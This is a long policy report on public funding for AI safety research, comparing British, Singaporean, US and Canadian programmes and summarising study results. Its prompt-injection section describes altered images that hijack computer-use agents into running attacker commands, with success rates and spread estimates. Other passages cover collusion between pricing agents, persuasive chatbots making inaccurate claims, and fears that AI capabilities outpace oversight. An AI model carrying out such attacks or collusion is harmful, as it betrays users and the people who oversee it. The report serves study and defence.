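Most of the new area seems to be regrouped from the June list. One of its two challenges, checking scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts, was the fifth interpretability challenge in June. The other, maintaining a defensible case for trusting a system over time, resembles a June challenge on tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use. The clearest addition is in the control area, which now includes AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves. Poisoned training data no longer has its own challenge, although a team could probably still fit it under a broader heading.

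Revising the list twice a year lets the programme respond to new products without waiting for a new budget. The drawback is that each award lasts twelve months, so the list will usually have changed at least once, and perhaps twice, by the time a team finishes its project. This does no harm if DARPA judges the team by the question it set out to answer. But universities have to recruit people before they can bid, and a department that hires specialists for one list may find that the next no longer covers their field. A funder that copies the idea could commit to keeping some challenges for several years and revise only the rest.

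### What an open call brought in

Britain's call for systemic safety grants, by contrast, set only a broad theme and let researchers supply the questions. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications. It names seven subject groups but doesn't assign each project to one, so the table below does so based on the projects' titles.

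The table also sorts the projects by what they study, using this rule:

- A project is about a *language-model application* if its title names a language-model product, or an agent with a job to do outside a game or simulation.
- It is about *another AI system* if the title names some other AI technology or method. This includes agents studied in games.
- It is about an *institution* if the title mentions AI only in general terms and the subject is a workplace, an industry, a public service or a way of handling failures.

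| Subject | Language-model application | Another AI system | Institution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes fields such as health, law and finance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Workers and public-sector staff | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| How AI agents interact | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
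| Safer decisions by AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |

The five projects on language-model applications cover the oversight of clinical language models, agents in judicial decisions, agents that operate a computer, agents in telecommunications networks, and agents that help people judge whether information is true. This count is based on project titles, which are weak evidence, and it depends on the rule for inclusion. Only the clinical project has "LLM" in its title, so requiring that term would reduce the count to one. A broader rule would add two projects on agents in games and one on vision-language models that work out where a photograph was taken, for a total of eight. The project on "resilience and accountability in artificial intelligence navigation" fits no category well, and the table lists it under institutions.

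Most of the money did not go to research on language-model products, whichever figure is used. This partly reflects the institute's theme, which covered infrastructure and society as a whole. The institute has published only the titles of the winning proposals, so it is unclear whether researchers proposed few studies of such products or reviewers rejected them.

The seven institutional projects are the best argument for the open call, because they include topics that a workshop of AI companies and defence officials would have been unlikely to propose. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads a project on what workers need to counter AI risks, which includes training for trade union members. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is designing a process for investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace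 safety regulator, has a project on high-hazard industries.

No project title mentions companion chatbots, mental health or children, although the 2026 Singapore list includes them among its urgent subjects. Each high-stakes field also tends to have only one project, so nobody can compare, for example, two ways of supervising a clinical assistant. A second call for applications could be limited to the missing subjects, which would fill those gaps while still drawing on outsiders' ideas.

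### The same study under three calls

A national call can differ greatly from an international list, as Singapore's own example shows. In June 2024, before the Consensus existed, DTC Singapore, a digital trust centre at Nanyang Technological University, issued its *Innovation Grant Call*. It offered up to S$1 million for a twelve-month project. The first of its three themes was computing on sensitive data without revealing it, and the second was decentralised technology such as blockchain analysis and digital identity. Language models appeared only under the third, "trusted accreditation", which covered hallucination, disinformation, harmful content and copyright alongside the older concerns of fairness and transparency.

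Comparing that call, AI Forge and the British projects against the list of topics in the Singapore Consensus shows which topics each one omits.

| Topic in the Consensus | AI Forge (2026) | UK systemic safety projects | DTC Singapore (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Tests that predict performance in military use | Certifying agents; mapping risks in particular industries | Services and platforms for assessing the risks of foundation models |
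| Building trustworthy systems | Explanations of behaviour; resistance to poisoned data | Confidential computing; models of hard choices | Privacy-preserving computation; fairness; alignment with human values |
| Control after deployment | A main heading | Oversight of clinical language models | Secure operation, with no unauthorised changes |
| Societal resilience (added in 2026) | Little | Worker training, public disorder, learning from incidents | Limiting the effects of a collective failure of AI systems |
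| Who frames the question | Companies and defence agencies | The applicant | A research institute and a company together |

The retrieval study from the worked example would have faced a different obstacle in each country. In Singapore, the researchers would have needed a company with a local presence to contribute staff, and a "well-defined real-life use case", a requirement the hospital assistant would easily have met. In Britain, they would have had to show that the fault threatened many hospitals at once. The study's scientific question matches a published AI Forge challenge almost word for word, but the team would have to pursue it for a defence or intelligence user.

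All three programmes work on a timescale of about a year, which unintentionally shapes the research agenda. A year is long enough to find out why an assistant retrieves the wrong page, but probably too short to learn whether junior doctors who train using AI drafts become worse at writing and checking notes. The second question may be more important for a health service.

### From safety to security

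In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle explained why in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that AI abilities that matter for national security had clearly risen over eighteen months, that models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that the institute had found a way round the safeguards of every model it tested. He also argued that the faster the country dealt with such risks, the faster people could take up the technology. In a letter to Parliament, he added that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A written statement to Parliament promised tests of both open and closed models from any country.

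The AI Security Institute published a new research agenda in May 2025, and misuse and loss of control gained most from the change. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists cyber misuse, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among the agenda's subjects and reports more emphasis on technical remedies. The institute organised its work on those remedies around misuse and loss of control.

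Bias was the topic that most clearly lost priority when the government said that the renamed institute would not focus on it or on freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with AI and society, objected that this would leave a range of harms to people unaddressed. The government's position has some merit, since other public bodies already enforce discrimination law and an institute with limited staff has to choose what to study. But bias and safety are hard to separate in an application. If a hospital's AI assistant leaves out more of the relevant history for patients whose notes are in poor English, those patients face a greater risk of the wrong treatment, and the problem needs study whether it is called bias or a clinical fault.

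However, less changed than the new name suggests. Societal resilience and the influence of AI on human opinions stayed on the research agenda, and after the renaming the institute announced its 20 systemic grants, which included funding for union training. The introduction to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* still presents dealing with risk as a way to build public trust and ensure safe adoption.

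The less obvious effect on research into deployed products is a shift from accidents to attacks. A study of prompt injection fits a security agenda well because it involves an attacker. The retrieval fault, which gives doctors poor answers on some afternoons, has no attacker and doesn't threaten anyone's control over AI, so it doesn't fit easily into an agenda built on misuse and loss of control. Ordinary faults like this may do more total harm than attacks in a field such as health, but nobody has the figures to say so with confidence.

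Events in the autumn of 2026 shifted the institute's focus further towards the companies that train the most advanced models. On 12 October Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, announced in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute would take a significant part in shaping technical standards. The institute published its priorities the same afternoon. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices that developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work out best practice with developers, which might later inform formal standards, and says that it does not seek to impose requirements. The paper is intended for developers, so a hospital that wants to test an assistant it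 has just built would need other guidance.

The institute's directors then wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors warn that companies now use AI to build their next models and that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they say they are highly uncertain about this. Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office calls on other nations to support the first principle.

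If the directors are right, spending on loss of control is urgent and a funder could reasonably put hospital summaries second. Their uncertainty doesn't weaken this case much, because a modest chance of a very large harm can justify a large share of the budget, though not all of it. The two kinds of research draw on partly different people, and a specialist in clinical workflow will not start studying how AI companies train their next models because the ministry has changed its priorities. Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are already a problem for anyone who runs a service connected to the internet, so even a funder concerned only with security has a reason to keep studying deployed systems.

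A fortnight before the letter, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) gave the opposite advice in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They think the institute depends too heavily on testing models before release. The institute has no legal power to demand access, and in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that it instead support the British assurance industry by maintaining shared testing software and helping to define what public buyers should require. They accept that this would go beyond its present remit and need a political decision.

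They also advise the institute against "becoming a research funder". It already gives grants, so in practice this means not expanding them. Their reason is that the institute's technical staff are scarce and should do the work that no one else can do. This is sensible for the institute, but it leaves open who would pay for research on deployed products. The obvious candidates are the UK's research councils, the health service's research arm and the regulators. Each would need to set its own agenda, rather than assume the institute will do so, and to include ordinary faults as well as attacks.

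## What the research examines and what it has found

Five research problems recur in the funders' agendas: agents that obey instructions hidden in what they read, failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch, mistakes in clinics and public services, the effects of chatbots on their users, and the behaviour of many agents interacting. Published results cover these problems very unevenly. British researchers have run persuasion experiments on tens of thousands of people, while the one UK systemic safety grant for overseeing language models in clinics appears to have produced no publication yet.

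### Prompt injection and agents that operate computers

Prompt injection works because the deployer's instructions, the user's request and any web page an agent opens all reach the model as one input, and nothing in the model reliably marks which parts have authority. In a chatbot that only answers questions, a successful injection produces a bad answer, but it can make an agent send or delete a file.

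Agents that operate a computer are also exposed through the screen, because any picture on it becomes part of the model's input. Such an agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser labels the buttons and text. The model then writes the next action as a short piece of code, which other software turns into mouse clicks and keystrokes.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tested whether altered images could make any agent that captured one in a screenshot abandon its task and run an attacker's commands. The images were desktop backgrounds and social media posts, changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The agents used open models from the Llama 3.2 family and ran in a Microsoft test environment.

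An image tuned to one task and one screen worked every time on that pair. When the agent had a new task on the same screen, the image worked 31% to 100% of the time, but it never worked on a different screen. Images tuned on a dozen tasks and a dozen screens were much more dangerous. The ranges below cover two harmful behaviours and, except in the last row, both settings.

| Test condition | Success when the model always picks its likeliest output | Success when it samples its output at random |
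|---|---|---|
| Tasks and screens used in tuning | 100% | 90–93% |
| New tasks and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New tasks and screens, different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Agent finds its own way to the social media site, new screens | 42–67% | 38–45% |

In the last row, which is closest to ordinary use, the attack worked about half the time. It mostly failed against a model that wasn't used in the tuning. The tuning also requires access to a model's internal parameters, which attackers have for open models but usually not for closed ones. Aichberger and colleagues reply that if agents became as common as chatbots, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines.

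Their acknowledgements list a "UK AISI Fast Grant" to Adel Bibi, along with UKRI fellowships and many other funders. Bibi leads one of the 20 projects that the UK AI Security Institute chose in its systemic safety call. The institute launched that call under the name "fast grants", so the grant almost certainly came from it. The work was cheap for AI research. The evaluations took roughly 300 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, which would probably cost a few thousand pounds to rent.

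The project's title lists "formulations, evaluations, and certification", and this paper falls under evaluations. It describes several defences without testing them. One is a verifier, a separate program that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, so a doctored image can't influence it. Another is to blur or crop screenshots, which might defeat the attack but could also stop the agent from reading the screen. For now, Aichberger and colleagues advise people to avoid such agents or run them on an isolated virtual machine that holds no sensitive data.

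*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, argues more broadly for defences outside the model. It says engineers should treat the model as a component they can't trust and enforce fixed rules in the surrounding software. For example, the software might block a hospital agent that summarises incoming email from sending anything to an outside address, whatever its model writes. The paper reviews eleven real attacks and argues that these principles could have prevented them, though this argument relies on hindsight. It also lists the research problems that stand in the way of building such systems.

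A funder could reasonably pay for trials of the verifier next, provided that the researchers count false alarms as well as blocked attacks. If a verifier wrongly stops 1% of legitimate actions and a typical task takes 50 actions, the chance of finishing a task without interruption is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Users will look for a way to switch off a verifier that interrupts about four tasks in ten.

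### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

A hospital's AI assistant that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers will pass almost any test the hospital could run. If a million people each ask it a question, about ten will get dangerous advice. Testers who see no failures can still calculate an upper limit on how often the assistant is likely to fail.

Let *p* be the share of questions on which the assistant fails, and suppose that testers ask *n* questions independently. The chance that every answer is clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so the testers can rule out any rate at which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

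(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that testers who always use this method will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. Three hundred clean tests bound the failure rate at about 1 in 100, 3,000 at about 1 in 1,000, and 300,000 at about 1 in 100,000. If exactly one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need about 470,000 tests in total to reach 1 in 100,000.

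The rule is useful for checking small clinical studies. In the trial at the children's emergency department, none of the 58 discharge documents had an error rated as seriously consequential. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 20.

Running 300,000 tests is difficult because somebody has to judge each answer. At two minutes each, doctors would need 10,000 hours. A second language model could do the marking, but if it wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, doctors would have to sort through 300 false alarms. The questions must also be independent and resemble those that real users ask, so 300,000 rewordings of the same thousand questions provide much less evidence than 300,000 independent ones. The bound doesn't apply to attackers, who deliberately look for weak spots. A new model or a new search program may also change the failure rate, so testers can't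 assume an old result applies to an updated product.

Statisticians in engineering and insurance have long had to estimate the risk of events without waiting for them to happen. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta has public funding to apply their methods to language models. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes the project as a unified way to quantify failures such as policy evasion and subtle safety violations, with standard tools that evaluators of language models rarely use. Jiang receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second, plus computing resources. The funding comes through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a research organisation, as part of an international alignment fund led by the UK's institute. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Jiang is a fellow, announced the award in February 2026, so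 the first year is not yet over.

CIFAR did not name the tools in its announcement. The best known is importance sampling, in which testers concentrate on the cases where they expect failures and then weight the results by how common those cases are. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's conversations are very long and that it fails only in those. If testers ran 3,000 long conversations without a failure, they could bound the failure rate for long conversations at 1 in 1,000, and the overall rate would be at most 1 in 100,000. Testing randomly chosen conversations would take about 100 times as many tests to establish the same bound.

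The saving depends entirely on knowing where the failures are. If the assistant also fails in short conversations, the 3,000 tests will miss those failures, and the testers will report a wrong bound. Jiang's project is officially about models, but it mostly needs knowledge about applications. For example, the heart-disease assistant had a retrieval fault, and nobody would have known to test long conversations without looking at how the search software used them.

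### Clinics and public services

Hospitals also face more common failures, which take much less work to monitor. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's summaries normally contain a serious mistake and that a software update doubles this to 4%. By the usual formula, a hospital that reviewed about 480 summaries after the update would have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the conventional 5% significance level. At five minutes a summary, the review would take a clinician 40 hours. A single hospital can spare that time, but it must decide what counts as a serious mistake, keep the drafts as well as the corrected versions, and know when the supplier has changed the assistant.

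Many hospitals lack that basic record-keeping. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health-policy institute at Duke University, drew on meetings with health systems, developers and regulators to describe gaps in how American providers track and monitor clinical AI. It defines a patient safety event broadly, including actions and omissions that could have caused harm but didn't. The false diabetes record in London would count under that definition, but a hospital that logs only injuries would not record it.

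Britain's main grant on the subject went to CLIO, short for Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight. Haris Shuaib leads it at Newton's Tree, a company that connects other firms' AI products to hospital record and imaging systems and monitors those products once they are running. CHAI's *Member Spotlight Q and A with Newton's Tree* describes the company as a "highway" between the products and the hospital systems. Newton's Tree could compare several suppliers' tools in the same hospitals, which academic researchers can rarely do. Because it also sells monitoring, other people would need to see its methods and data before relying on a finding that hospitals should buy more monitoring.

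CLIO appears to have published nothing. The UK AI Security Institute, which gave each project up to £200,000, expected findings within twelve months, and that period has passed. The delay may have an innocent cause, such as slow hospital approvals, or the company may have put what it learned straight into its product. Either way, hospitals cannot use the work to learn how to supervise an assistant.

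Other grants in the same call deal with public services more widely. A team at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin is studying the safety of AI systems in the public sector, and one at Ulster University is studying agents in judicial decisions. Mistakes can be harder to catch in these settings than in clinics, because an official who reads a bad summary of a benefits claim may never meet the claimant, whereas a doctor can look at the patient.

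Members of the public also ask chatbots medical questions, with no clinician to check the answers. In a British survey, 67% of respondents trusted language models for health information, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*. *The Deployment Gap*, an essay on healthcare AI, describes an experiment in which Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK access to leading models and asked them to assess a medical problem. The models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time when working alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time.

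It is unclear whether public money paid for that experiment, but public funders should copy its design, because the 94.9% figure alone does not measure how well the product works when people use it. Users may have left out symptoms that the test script included, or they may have received the right answer among several and picked another.

### Persuasion

A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes and produce a supporting fact within a second, which no leaflet and few campaigners can do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much this changes people's opinions and what increases the effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Several of them worked at the AI Security Institute, and they acknowledge Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the UK government funds.

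Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The team compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model moved opinion 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by a model.

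The team varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with simply "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
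| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Personal data added very little to AI's persuasive power, though many people had feared it would be the main source. For anyone funding research on applications, the instruction and the reply-picking software are more important, because a deployer can add both to a model that somebody else trained. The reply-picking software raised a small open model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the earlier GPT-4o. A safety test of the small model as its developer released it would have missed this increase.

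More persuasive conversations were also less accurate. The team used a language model to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of them accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims quickly.

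*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. The AI Security Institute supported the study, according to its acknowledgements. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching on the AI's methods, the gap was 4.1 points.

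The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the team made it write short messages at a human pace. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. A deployer worried about undue influence could therefore limit the length and speed of replies, although users would also learn less. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether limiting only one would be enough.

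Both sets of experiments used paid volunteers, and few people would argue about politics with a chatbot for fifteen minutes without being paid. The effects also faded. When the team went back to 2,782 of the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate trial, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody has yet measured the effect of having such conversations every week, although many people use chatbots that often.

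### Emotional reliance

The worry about companion chatbots is that developers tune them to please people in short tests, while users talk to them for months. A warm, flattering style may please users in the first conversation and then encourage a habit that does them no good. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, and in addictions the wanting can persist after the liking has gone.

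Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Five of the seven authors list the AI Security Institute as an affiliation, so public money paid for at least some of their time. The team randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The model came in five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, which the team made by directly adjusting its internal activity. This method gives finer control than written instructions, and participants can't override it through conversation. Half the conversations were about emotional and personal matters and half about politics, and some versions remembered earlier chats.

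In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more inclined, by a similar amount, to look for AI companionship in future. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that setting. Memory of earlier chats made little difference.

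A month of warm conversation had no measurable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 of a standard deviation) than those who discussed politics. They did no worse than a separate group who talked to the model only once, which suggests they missed a small benefit rather than suffered harm. The team did not assign people to those two groups at random, so the comparison is weak.

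Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings changed. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. Among people who had emotional conversations with a warm version of the AI, one more in every 11 showed this pattern than among people who discussed politics with a cold version. The pattern was identified from ratings of sadness and likeability, which fall far short of a clinical diagnosis. The participants were a cross-section of adults, so the trial provides little evidence about lonely teenagers or people in a mental-health crisis, who are the main reason for public concern.

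The trial's most useful lesson for funders is that short studies can mislead. An evaluator who ran only the first session would have recommended the warm version, and developers who tune their products on single conversations are making the same choice for many users. Demand is also large, with a third of the participants having used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots.

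### Many agents together

A company can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know how that agent will behave among other companies' agents. Problems can spread from one agent to the next, or arise even when each agent does what its owner wants.

Aichberger's team suggests that the attack could spread between agents. An agent hijacked by an altered image could repost the image, which other agents would then capture in their screenshots. The team left experiments on this to future work, but the condition for spread is the same as for an infectious disease. If each hijacked agent exposes *k* others, a share *s* of those run a vulnerable model, and the attack succeeds with probability *a*, then each hijacked agent produces *k* × *s* × *a* more, and the attack grows if that number is above one. With a success rate of 0.4, close to the lower figures in the table above, and one agent in ten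 running a vulnerable model, each hijacked agent would have to expose more than 25 others. If every agent ran the vulnerable model, three would be enough. Such an attack would therefore spread far more easily in a market where most agents share one model than in a market with many models, and testing a single agent would not reveal this difference.

Collusion is harder to spot because nothing has broken. Imagine two shops whose agents set prices every week. If both keep prices high, each shop earns £6,000 a week. An agent that undercuts the other earns £10,000 once, after which the other retaliates and both earn £3,000 from then on. Let *d* be the value that an agent places on next week's money relative to this week's. Keeping prices high is the better plan when

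6,000/(1 − *d*) ≥ 10,000 + 3,000*d*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57. Any sensible business values next week's income at far more than 57% of this week's, so two agents instructed only to make money could settle on high prices with no agreement between them. A regulator who read their instructions would find nothing wrong.

Publicly funded teams at Edinburgh and King's College London study how agents compete and cooperate, and one at Leeds studies agents in telecommunications networks. The UK AI Security Institute says that the research in game environments should explain how competition or collusion might emerge "without designer intent". In Canada, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto has $165,000 from the programme that supports Jiang. According to Brooks, Jin aims to develop provable guarantees, based on game theory, that limit misaligned behaviour when several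 agents work together. In the pricing example, such a guarantee might be a market rule that makes retaliation impossible, so that undercutting is always profitable.

Proofs of this kind assume that each agent consistently pursues a known goal. Language models often don't, since they also imitate patterns in the text they learned from and can behave differently after a small change in wording. An agent might fail to collude when theory predicts it will, or keep cooperating when theory predicts it will not. Experiments with real agents therefore need to accompany the proofs, but so far publicly funded work has produced more plans than measurements.

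### The ARIA pilot

Most of the studies above examine one problem with one method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to combine methods in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, evaluators observe ordinary people using it for an everyday purpose. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

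The tasks were deliberately harmless. One application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect diets and allergies, which represented the risks of personalisation, and a travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods. An application could break its rules by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something permitted. Counting the second as a failure is sensible because an assistant that refuses every question would otherwise get a perfect score.

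Field testers first chatted with an application about anything they liked, then used it for the assigned task until they had what they needed. Afterwards they rated its accuracy and helpfulness, and said whether they trusted it and would act on its advice. Seven trained annotators read the 508 conversations. NIST (2025) combined their judgements with the testers' answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published three examples.

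| Level of testing | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task. Within each column, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, and each application did worst at a different level. If NIST had used only fixed prompts, the television guide would have looked fairly safe. But it did poorly with ordinary users, where it got the best possible mark for not revealing spoilers but poor marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying. It seems to have avoided spoilers by not telling people much.

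The annotators often struggled to decide whether an application had broken its rules. In an initial set of 964 judgements, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in 111 cases. In the rest, an earlier answer had made the question irrelevant or undecidable. In a calibrated set, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. The share of violations among clear answers fell from 29% to 18%, although the two sets may not cover the same conversations. If trained readers have this much trouble judging plot spoilers, they will have more trouble judging clinical advice, so a funder should budget for annotation as well as testing.

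The pilot has shown that the three methods can be used together and that differences between their results can be informative, but not that an application that avoids revealing how a television series ends will also protect a patient's address. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty, which the example scores lack. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later rounds will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance, and ARIA is not a certification programme.

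In another exercise under the ARIA name, in October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says NIST never published the findings.

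## Choosing a way to fund the research

Staff of the AI Security Institute ran the persuasion experiments themselves. An outside team used a small grant for its work on altered images that hijack agents. Singapore has introduced hospitals and other deployers to commercial testers and left the two sides to agree on a price. These arrangements differ in who can take part, how long the work can last and who sees the results, so choosing the wrong one can spoil a study even if the research question is good.

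### Research by the state's own institute

A government can hire the researchers itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, according to its publication *The Alignment Project*. At an assumed £120,000 a year each, including overheads, 100 staff would cost £12 million a year, more than twice the institute's whole Challenge Fund for outside researchers. The institute's directors choose the studies within a remit that ministers set, with no application process.

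Funding that covers a series of studies suits questions that one study can't answer. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much chatbots shift public opinion, then compared the chatbots with champion debaters, and later checked whether the effects had lasted. A university team would probably have needed a new grant for each step.

The weakness is that the institute's remit can change before the work is finished. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical assessment of AI governance, notes that the institute rests on a ministerial decision rather than legislation, and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, though the second shift seems to be the formal adoption of the first. Even one such change could easily take the institute's staff off a study of ordinary faults in hospital software, while a university with a signed grant agreement would normally be able to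 finish.

### Small grants for stated problems

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported. Grants of £50,000 to £200,000 would pay for 25 to 100 projects. Universities, research bodies and non-profits in any country could apply. The institute described its priority problems and decided which projects to fund. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's listing of tenders and grants, gives 1 August 2025 as the closing date. The institute appears not to have published a list of winners.

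The AI Security Institute pays its Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. The institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) describes this as a help to smaller organisations, which would otherwise have to wait until the project ended to be paid. A team that spends £200,000 over a year still has to find about £17,000 before the first payment arrives. This is easy for a university but might be hard for a small charity. In exceptional cases, the institute will consider paying one instalment in advance.

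Grants of this size suit a narrow question that an existing team can start on immediately. A trial of the verifier that Aichberger and colleagues proposed would be a good candidate, because it needs a test environment and a few researchers but no hospital.

Small grants are much less suited to research inside a deployer. A council or a hospital trust doesn't obviously count as a university, research body or charity, so it would probably have to join as another organisation's partner, and the academics would spend part of a short grant negotiating access to its records. Small grants also leave nobody responsible for combining the results. If five teams each define a "serious mistake" differently, the funder can't add up their figures.

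### A pooled fund

In a pooled fund, governments, companies and charities pay for projects chosen through one call. The AI Security Institute leads one such fund, the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million for research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, UKRI and public bodies from Canada and Australia.

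The UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Grants are normally between £50,000 and £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum. An assessment panel recommends projects and a selection board decides which to fund.

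The partners share a funding call, but their terms differ. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly, and six to twenty-four months for projects in general. Some partners accept applications from companies, and some add their own scoring methods. Universities and charities receive grants, whereas a company may receive venture capital in exchange for equity. A team's freedom to publish can also depend on who funds it.

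A national funder can join an international programme and keep control of its own budget, as Canada's part shows. CIFAR committed $1 million and supports four projects, all led by researchers in Canada, with $165,000 each for a year. The total is $660,000, which leaves about enough to extend two of the projects for a second year. Brooks explains that the researchers also get expert support, which CIFAR didn't have to build an international programme to provide.

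Pooling money suits a subject that many funders care about but none wants to pay for alone. It also attracts applicants the funders would not have reached separately. One pooled fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

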